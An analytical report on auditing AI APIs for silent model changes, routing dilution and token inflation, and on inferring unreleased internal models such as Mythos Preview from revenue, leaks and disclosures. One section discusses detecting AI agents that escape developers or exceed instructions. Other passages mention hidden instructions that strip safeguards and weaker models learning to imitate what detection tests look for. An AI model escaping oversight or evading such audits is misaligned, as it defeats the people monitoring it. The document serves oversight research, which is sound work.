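He was only partly right about the timing. The March 8 date is within a few days of the effort change, but most of the decline in his data came earlier. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. Estimated reasoning length fell by two thirds in February, then only from 720 to 600 characters after the effort change. His baseline period ended on February 8, a day before the date Cherny gave for the new way of reasoning. The largest break in the logs therefore probably reflects the release of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had announced, while the effort change, which Anthropic later called a mistake, hardly shows.

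Vanik's explanation was also partly right. He thought Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning, and the lower default effort did cut it for most users. But he claimed that the decline matched the hiding of the reasoning "precisely", although his own figures put most of the decline weeks earlier. His suggestion that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy has even weaker support. Estimates varied more by hour after March 8, but the highest, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks. He did not identify the caching bug, which affected only the last week of his data.

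It is unclear whether the two defaults affected Vanik. He later said that he had set effort to the maximum and turned off the new way of reasoning, in which case neither should have affected him, but he did not say when he had done so. Cherny's reply also suggests that the reasoning text saved in the logs was a summary, and a shorter summary does not necessarily mean less reasoning. Vanik asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens with each answer, which would have shown whether the model was reasoning less. OpenAI already reports this number, so its customers can measure reasoning instead of estimating it.

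Nobody has established the size of the decline. The only figure Anthropic gave, a 3 percent drop in one evaluation, concerned the instruction to keep answers short, which came after Vanik's logs ended. A small average drop can also include severe problems for some users. The bug, for example, affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. But a 70 percent fall in reads per edit does not mean that the model became 70 percent worse.

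Company-level data would have been even less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, while it was moving enterprises to metered billing, so extra revenue from the remaining customers could easily have hidden the cancellations.

### How a bug drained usage limits

Like other agents, Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request, and Anthropic bills the cached part at a tenth of the normal price. The cache works only if the beginning of the new request exactly matches the stored text.

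Anthropic had meant Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cached copy would have expired by then, so the deletion would have saved money. The bug made Claude Code delete reasoning again on every later turn. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the text after that point no longer matched the cache and the model had to process it again.

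At Opus 4.6's prices, 100,000 tokens of conversation cost 5 cents when read from the cache and 50 cents otherwise. Over 20 requests, that is $1 or $10. The real increase would have been smaller, because the text before each deletion could still match the cache, and Anthropic did not publish a figure. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain the reports of usage limits running out too quickly.

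The total number of tokens would barely have changed, since the model processed about the same conversation either way. Only a log that separates cached from fresh input would have revealed the problem. A sudden fall in the cached share is a good reason to suspect a fault in the software around the model.

### Tests that need only one token

Test prompts avoid many of the problems with logs because the tester sends the same input every time. The cheapest methods use only the first token of the answer.

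A model assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded these values. They compared averages because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process several customers' requests together.

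Suppose one token's log probability averages −1.2 in the first period and −1.5 in the second, while another's moves from −2.0 to −1.9. The average absolute difference is 0.2. The tester then pools the results from both periods and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. If random splits almost never give a difference as large as 0.2, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

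This method can detect a single step of additional training, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter returned. A provider can also obstruct it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests there impossible.

None of the 37 suspected changes in that study was at OpenAI, although the researchers monitored 19 of its endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate across all providers, they would have found about six there. OpenAI's endpoints were therefore probably more stable than most, at least by this strict test.

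Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a version that needs only the text of the answer. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero, so the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. For a few inputs, which they call border inputs, the two most likely tokens are almost tied, and the answer switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the answers then disappears.

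Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs and sent each three times, because one input is not enough. If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, three requests with the same input will all return the same token in 25 percent of cases. With five such inputs, the chance that this happens for all of them is about 0.1 percent.

Researchers found border inputs for 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they tried. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier sample for 23 days, and 8 of them changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint a year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The rates are not strictly comparable because the thresholds and endpoints differed.

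Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who had not read the changelog would still have been requesting the old model by name. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that his team is still monitoring many endpoints and plans to publish live results, which would give outsiders a record of dates to compare with usage data.

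Border inputs work less well when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. The study of 131 endpoints left out those costing more than about $0.50 per million tokens on average, including Claude Opus. It therefore provides little evidence about the most expensive models, whose changes matter most to forecasters.

### Comparing whole answers

Testers can also compare longer answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue short passages from Wikipedia and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If two sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers within one set. The distance between the sets is

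$$D = m_{AA} + m_{BB} - 2m_{AB}$$

where $m_{AA}$ and $m_{BB}$ are the average numbers of matches within each set and $m_{AB}$ is the average number between them. If answers share 12 tokens within each set but only 9 across sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If they share 12 in every comparison, it is zero. As with log probabilities, random reshuffling shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

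For an open model, the tester can use the developer's published weights as the reference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's version. Some were further from it than a completely different model would have been. For a closed model, the tester has to use answers saved earlier from the same API as the reference.

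In simulations, the test typically caught 77 percent of changes such as watermarking or quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that it caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent, about the rate that false alarms alone would produce. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, so making the test more sensitive would risk flagging honest providers.

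*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by how predictable its words are to the local copy. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. Over many prompts, a cluster of very high or very low ranks indicates a different model. The prompts come from real conversations, which should make it harder for a provider to recognise the test and treat it differently, though the researchers did not check this.

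With 100 prompts, Zhu and colleagues reliably detected hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards, but they had more trouble detecting quantisation. Their test detected 4-bit Gemma 39 percent of the time, averaged over every possible share of replaced traffic, compared with 21 percent for Gao's method. Neither method reliably detected the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues had more success with 8-bit models in their own study, probably partly because they collected 250 answers per test instead of 100 and compared tokens instead of characters.

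Outsiders can't run the rank-based test on the flagship Claude or GPT models, because it requires a local copy of the model. The test can also react to harmless differences. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, added the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" to four open models, the test raised an alarm in 37 percent of trials on average, and in 97 percent for one model.

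The table compares the cost of a year of hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices. The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers tested small changes to open models. The border-input figure comes from a somewhat larger set of models than the other figures.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per year | Score |
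|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the API | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Visible first token | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model equality testing | Reference answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Correct answers | $332 | 0.88 |

Chauvin and colleagues improved model equality testing by setting the temperature to zero. The test then reached 0.88 for $67 a year, still 30 times the cost of using border inputs.

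### When only some requests change

These tests are weaker when a change affects only part of the traffic. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks. If a tester had sent 15 requests at the peak, only two or three on average would have reached a faulty server, which could easily look like noise.

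A company that resells access to many models can deliberately send some requests to the promised model and others to a weaker substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this routing dilution. To detect it, the paper proposes estimating how much each answer reveals about the model behind it, then calculating how many answers the tester needs. The paper also cites work showing that a weaker model can learn to imitate the answers these tests look for.

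A test also has to use the product that the customer uses. None of the three Claude Code changes would have affected a test of Anthropic's API with fixed settings. To notice the lower effort setting, the tester would have had to send prompts through Claude Code with its default settings. The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test would have had to include that wait.

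### Longer answers and wrong token counts

A provider that charges by the token can also raise bills by making answers longer. Chen and colleagues showed that a hidden instruction or a small amount of extra training could make a model's answers more than ten times as long, usually with little loss of accuracy. In billing data alone, the increase could look as if the model had started reasoning for longer or customers were giving it harder work.

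To detect such inflation, Chen and colleagues asked each of 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. A normal model might write 100 tokens the first time and 300 the second. If the provider has already lengthened the answers, the model might write 1,000 tokens and then 1,200, because its answers have little room left to grow. The auditor gives a question one point if the second answer is at most 60 percent longer than the first, and two points if it is the same length or shorter. If the three highest scores add up to at least three, the service fails the audit.

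In controlled tests, this method detected 85 percent of inflation on average across different shares of manipulated requests, with false alarms in less than 2 percent of trials. Chen and colleagues then sent 40 requests to each of 15 services that advertised GPT and similar models, and seven of the services failed the test.

Chen and colleagues stress that failing the test does not prove manipulation. All seven services that failed advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while all four offering the older GPT-4o mini passed. They set their thresholds using open models from other companies, and newer GPT models may respond less to requests for longer answers, especially if the token count includes reasoning. Running the same questions through OpenAI's own API would help distinguish this effect from inflation by the resellers.

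A provider could also report more tokens than the model produced, which requires a different check. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that catches false counts after about 70 requests, but the auditor needs access to the model. Customers without that access can run the visible answer through the provider's tokenizer and compare the result with the reported count, though this doesn't work for hidden reasoning.

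### Finding out whether the model is better or worse

A change in a model's answers does not show whether its capability rose or fell. In one test of a Mistral model, Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's method flagged Hugging Face's service every time, apparently because each answer was missing a space at the start. When they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21 percent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* includes a similar case, in which the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial tokenizer change. More training can also alter every answer while improving the model.

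To find out whether a change made the model better or worse, the tester has to give it the same tasks before and after the change and grade the results. The tasks should resemble the customer's own work and stay private, so that the provider cannot train on them. The settings and surrounding software should be the same as in normal use.

Such a benchmark needs many tasks to detect a small change. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 70 to 60 percent. The tester needs about 350 attempts before the change and 350 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate. For a fall from 70 to 67 percent, the tester needs about 3,800 attempts each time. Reusing the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out. But because small changes require so many attempts, several weeks of internal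 testing at Anthropic could miss the effect of a single instruction.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Long coding tasks cost far more to run than the short questions in most benchmarks.

Combining the two kinds of test is cheaper. The customer has to run the full benchmark once before any change, and then sends a one-token test every hour. While the one-token test finds no change, the old benchmark result probably still applies. When it finds one, the customer runs the benchmark again. The behaviour of a product such as Claude Code can change while the API stays the same, so the customer also needs to repeat some complete coding sessions on a schedule, including a few with a long break in the middle.

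## Detecting unreleased models and capability used only inside a company

A model without customers earns no revenue and adds nothing to public token counts. It only adds to the company's costs, where it is mixed in with training and experiments. Sales data are therefore least informative about unreleased models, which may be the most capable ones a company has. Outsiders have to rely on side effects, leaks and whatever the company decides to publish.

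### Models on trial under another name

Masked trials are a partial exception, because outsiders use the unreleased model without knowing who made it. OpenRouter began offering Optimus Alpha for free on April 10, 2025, and its *"Stealth" model* (2025) warned that the developer would log every prompt and answer. Four days later, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) disclosed that Optimus Alpha and another masked model, Quasar Alpha, had been tests of GPT-4.1.

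OpenRouter then closed the free versions and did not redirect requests to the paid model, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Usage under the masked names therefore stopped before an analyst could use it to learn how many people would pay.

While Quasar Alpha was free, it was the most-used programming model on OpenRouter for several days in a row, according to Kilo's *Quasar Alpha*. A model that was bad at programming would have been very unlikely to reach that rank, so the ranking was some evidence that Quasar was competent. It was very little evidence that Quasar was better than the paid models, because many developers will try any model that is free.

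Technical details suggested that OpenAI had made Quasar. Kilo noticed that the model labelled its requests to outside software in OpenAI's format and accepted a message field that only OpenAI and xAI supported. 16x Prompt adds that a Reddit user found that the model mishandled a Chinese phrase, which OpenAI's tokenizer stores as a single token. People had already reported the same bug in GPT-4o. This was not proof, because another company could have been using OpenAI's tokenizer, but it was much stronger evidence of the model's origin than a token count could be.

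Some developers stay anonymous for longer. *Ox Alpha*, a community page about a masked model that appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026, lists the model's technical limits but says its developer had not come forward. An analyst can then tell that somebody has a new model but can't add it to any company's record. A company that wants to keep a model secret will not put it on OpenRouter.

### Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use

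Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and Anthropic announced it on April 7. In those six weeks, several public signals changed as one might expect if Anthropic had a stronger model. Its annualised revenue rose 58 percent between the end of February and early April, chip rental prices rose, and paying customers ran into usage limits.

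All of this would probably have happened without Mythos. No customer was paying for Mythos, so the extra revenue came from released models such as Opus 4.6 and from the spread of Claude Code. The same demand can explain the usage limits and much of the rise in rents. The AI Futures Project's revenue equation would have converted the 58 percent rise into 3 ECI points. An analyst who inferred from this that Anthropic had a hidden model would have been right, but only by luck.

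Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, eight days after its staff got Mythos, and restored it on April 7, the day Mythos was announced. These dates are weak evidence that Mythos took computing power from customers until the announcement. Mythos probably needed more computing power after that day, because selected outside organisations started using it too. Anthropic also had a simpler reason to restore the setting, since users had complained.

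Even training a new model may not stand out in a company's spending. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $160 million at March 2026 rental prices. Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, so a run of that size would be about 3 percent of the quarter's bill. Mythos may have needed far more, but an outsider who noticed a larger bill could not have told whether it came from training or from extra capacity for customers.

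Outsiders heard about Mythos before April 7 through a leak. Bollinger and colleagues describe how Anthropic accidentally left material in an unsecured data cache in March, which revealed the model's existence, its capabilities and the company's risk assessment.

The best evidence of what Mythos could do was inside Anthropic, whose staff estimated that it made their coding four times as fast. In a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous September, the median estimate had been 1.25 times. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users and the later figure is a geometric mean. Customers could not see the speed-up, whatever its true size, and instead noticed Claude Code getting worse that spring.

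### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The paper gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the right token, and 0.76 to 47 percent.

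In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

OpenAI's revenue grew by an average of about 40 percent a quarter in 2025, but by only 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, just as models with much lower loss were coming out. An analyst relying on revenue would have concluded that OpenAI's progress was slowing.

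Public statements were a better guide. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI was commonly known to have failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power it could not exploit earlier. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work. Someone who followed these statements could have expected a jump, but not its size.

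METR plotted the models by release date, so the research and training behind the February bend must have happened earlier. An analyst searching for unusual spending in February would have been looking at the wrong month.

A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the rate of progress, because loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Companies make these improvements through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results on tasks. According to IT之家, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scores 137. An outsider who had seen only OpenAI's loss figures in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

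Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also reports two doubts about the measurement. One, from Toby Ord, is that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. The other is that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came almost two years before the curve bends, so it can't easily explain the bend.

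Unreleased models can change estimates of how fast the whole industry is advancing. METR's staff studied Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise stayed on trend, but Anthropic's internal models make that reading hard to defend.

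### What open-source intelligence can add

Bollinger and colleagues, at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, studied how to detect AI agents that have escaped their developers and agents that an institution has authorised but that exceed their instructions. They interviewed 14 people, from security engineers to specialists in monitoring nuclear non-proliferation. Detecting a stronger internal model is a different problem, but an investigator would use many of the same traces.

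Traces of unreleased models can be sorted into three tiers by the access an investigator needs. Anyone can examine the open tier, which includes public code repositories and databases of AI incidents. The semi-open tier, which includes some patterns in network traffic, requires access to a platform or network. The closed tier holds the most informative records, such as a company's internal logs, and requires legal powers, physical access to the machines or the company's permission.

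The public mostly cannot see a company's cloud bills or records of how it uses its chips. The study treats billing anomalies as complementary evidence and does not include them in its list of twelve observable traces. The closest entry covers procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which are easy to obtain but only moderately useful for detection.

One interviewee said the most reliable strategy available was to monitor network traffic to the few companies that run frontier models. This could expose an escaped agent that depends on one of those companies. But a company's staff can use its own model on its own servers without sending any traffic to an outside provider. The study says outsiders can see almost nothing of the agents that a business runs in its own cloud environment.

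Practitioners also disagreed about automated anomaly detection. A security engineer who had seen years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written rules for known threats had worked better. But an AI safety researcher considered anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. Both can be right, since a rule for a known threat requires a past example. Internal models provide few confirmed examples, and in the case of Mythos the useful clue was a leak.

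### How many agents would show up in revenue?

Suppose an unknown group of agents is buying tokens from Anthropic. If $R$ is daily revenue, $f$ is the smallest fractional change an analyst can detect and $c$ is what one agent spends a day, the number of agents needed is

$$n = \frac{fR}{c}$$

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. That is 0.00004 percent of daily revenue, so it would take about 74,000 such agents to cause a 3 percent disturbance.

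The $75 may be too low, because it leaves out the input that agents resend at every step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some much higher figures for its own research staff. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using over $7,000. The table shows how many agents or users it would take at each level of spending:

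| Smallest detectable change | At $75 a day | At $600 a day | At $7,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74,000 | 9,200 | 790 |
| 10% | 246,000 | 31,000 | 2,600 |

The 3 percent row is optimistic. With weekly noise of 10 percent, a cumulative-sum chart needs about nine months to detect even a 5 percent change. Outsiders also see Anthropic's exact revenue only once a quarter.

Unlike these agents, which customers pay for, a company's own agents add nothing to its revenue, however many it runs. They could show up in its costs, but the amounts are small. OpenAI's two figures imply that its researchers use an average of at least $940 of tokens a day, with the top tenth contributing $700 to that average and the next four tenths at least $240. A staff of 1,000 researchers would then use about $0.9 million of tokens a day at API prices. That is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue in August,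 and the true cost is lower because API prices include a profit margin.

At Google, for example, developers' use of internal AI tools rose sixfold between March and May 2026, but the increase amounted to only about 2 percent of the company's token total in May. Outsiders know about the rise because Google announced it.

Someone who can see individual accounts can detect much smaller increases in usage. An extra $75 in one day adds 3 percent to the daily bill of a customer who normally spends $2,500 a day, and 27 percent to that of a customer who spends $100,000 a year (about $274 a day). But a provider that watches many accounts will get many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged each of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers only once in a thousand days, staff would have about 12 false alarms to investigate every day.

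### What cloud providers, regulators and investors can see

| Observer | What they can see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Chips that a company rents; each account's bills and traffic | Work on the company's own servers or on rival clouds; often the content of requests |
| Regulators | Risk assessments that the law requires; records they have the power to demand | Routine figures on usage and computing, unless they ask |
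| Investors | Quarterly revenue and costs; risks that the company must disclose | Individual models and exact dates |

Cloud providers have the most detailed data, but Bollinger and colleagues note that these providers are not the organisations watching for AI safety risks. Large customers can also turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. A provider may then know that an AI company is using 20,000 chips without knowing which model is running on them.

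Regulators have some legal basis for asking about internal use. METR's *Notes* lists a guide to the main rules for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires large developers that assess catastrophic risk from internal use to send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. Officials could learn about a dangerous internal model from such a summary, but it need not include how much the company uses the model or how much better it is than the last one.

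Investors sometimes learn about a company's research before the public does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, said the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. The delay did not make headlines until Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about it on November 30. Outsiders can't check the original start date or see when training begins, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is more credible than an ordinary announcement.

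### Disclosures that would narrow the gap

If a company published every quarter how it divides its computing power between research and customers, an analyst could see whether slow revenue growth came from weak demand or from a decision to use more chips for research. Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders only an upper limit on the customers' share.

The split needs to distinguish between classes of model, because a simple split would still hide a great deal, as OpenAI's data show. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only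 about 2 percent, so someone who could see only the total would have had no reason to think anything had happened.

Figures on internal usage would reveal more. OpenAI reported that its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, whereas before June the agents had run for less time in total than the humans worked. Such a rise could come from better models or from staff getting used to the tools, as with customers' usage. A breakdown of usage by model, with the date staff first got each one, would help to separate the two causes. It would have shown Mythos Preview as a new entry on February 24.

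The share of research that AI does is closest to what forecasters want to know, but is also the hardest to measure. Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, not what they accomplish. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Publishing these data could therefore show whether suspicions about internal capability are exaggerated or justified.

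### Confidentiality

Companies have competitive reasons to withhold this information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study. A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, reports that Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence because it could have helped other AI developers. The public therefore cannot check some of METR's conclusions and has to rely on METR's judgement.

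Listed companies also have to consider securities law. Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz had thought the company might have to wait until its post-listing quiet period ended on December 14, and that investors could ask why the figures had not been in the prospectus. Microsoft had reported a loss of 0.819 for its own base model, measured on OpenAI's test data, before Anthropic published its curve.

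Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that OpenAI's decision to publish shows that the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. This goes too far, since a company may accept some commercial harm to promote a policy it wants others to adopt. But three companies published within two weeks, which suggests that the harm is tolerable, at least for past models. One of Bollinger's interviewees had considered voluntary sharing of safety data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic route. Regulation may still be the only realistic way to obtain more revealing figures, such as computing use by model.

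Kaplan favours placing outside auditors inside AI companies, among other measures. Auditors could check when and how much internal models were used without revealing this to competitors. Companies could publish the same figures months later, when they would be less useful to rivals but analysts could still use them to test their methods against confirmed changes. Regulators could not wait that long, because Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks.
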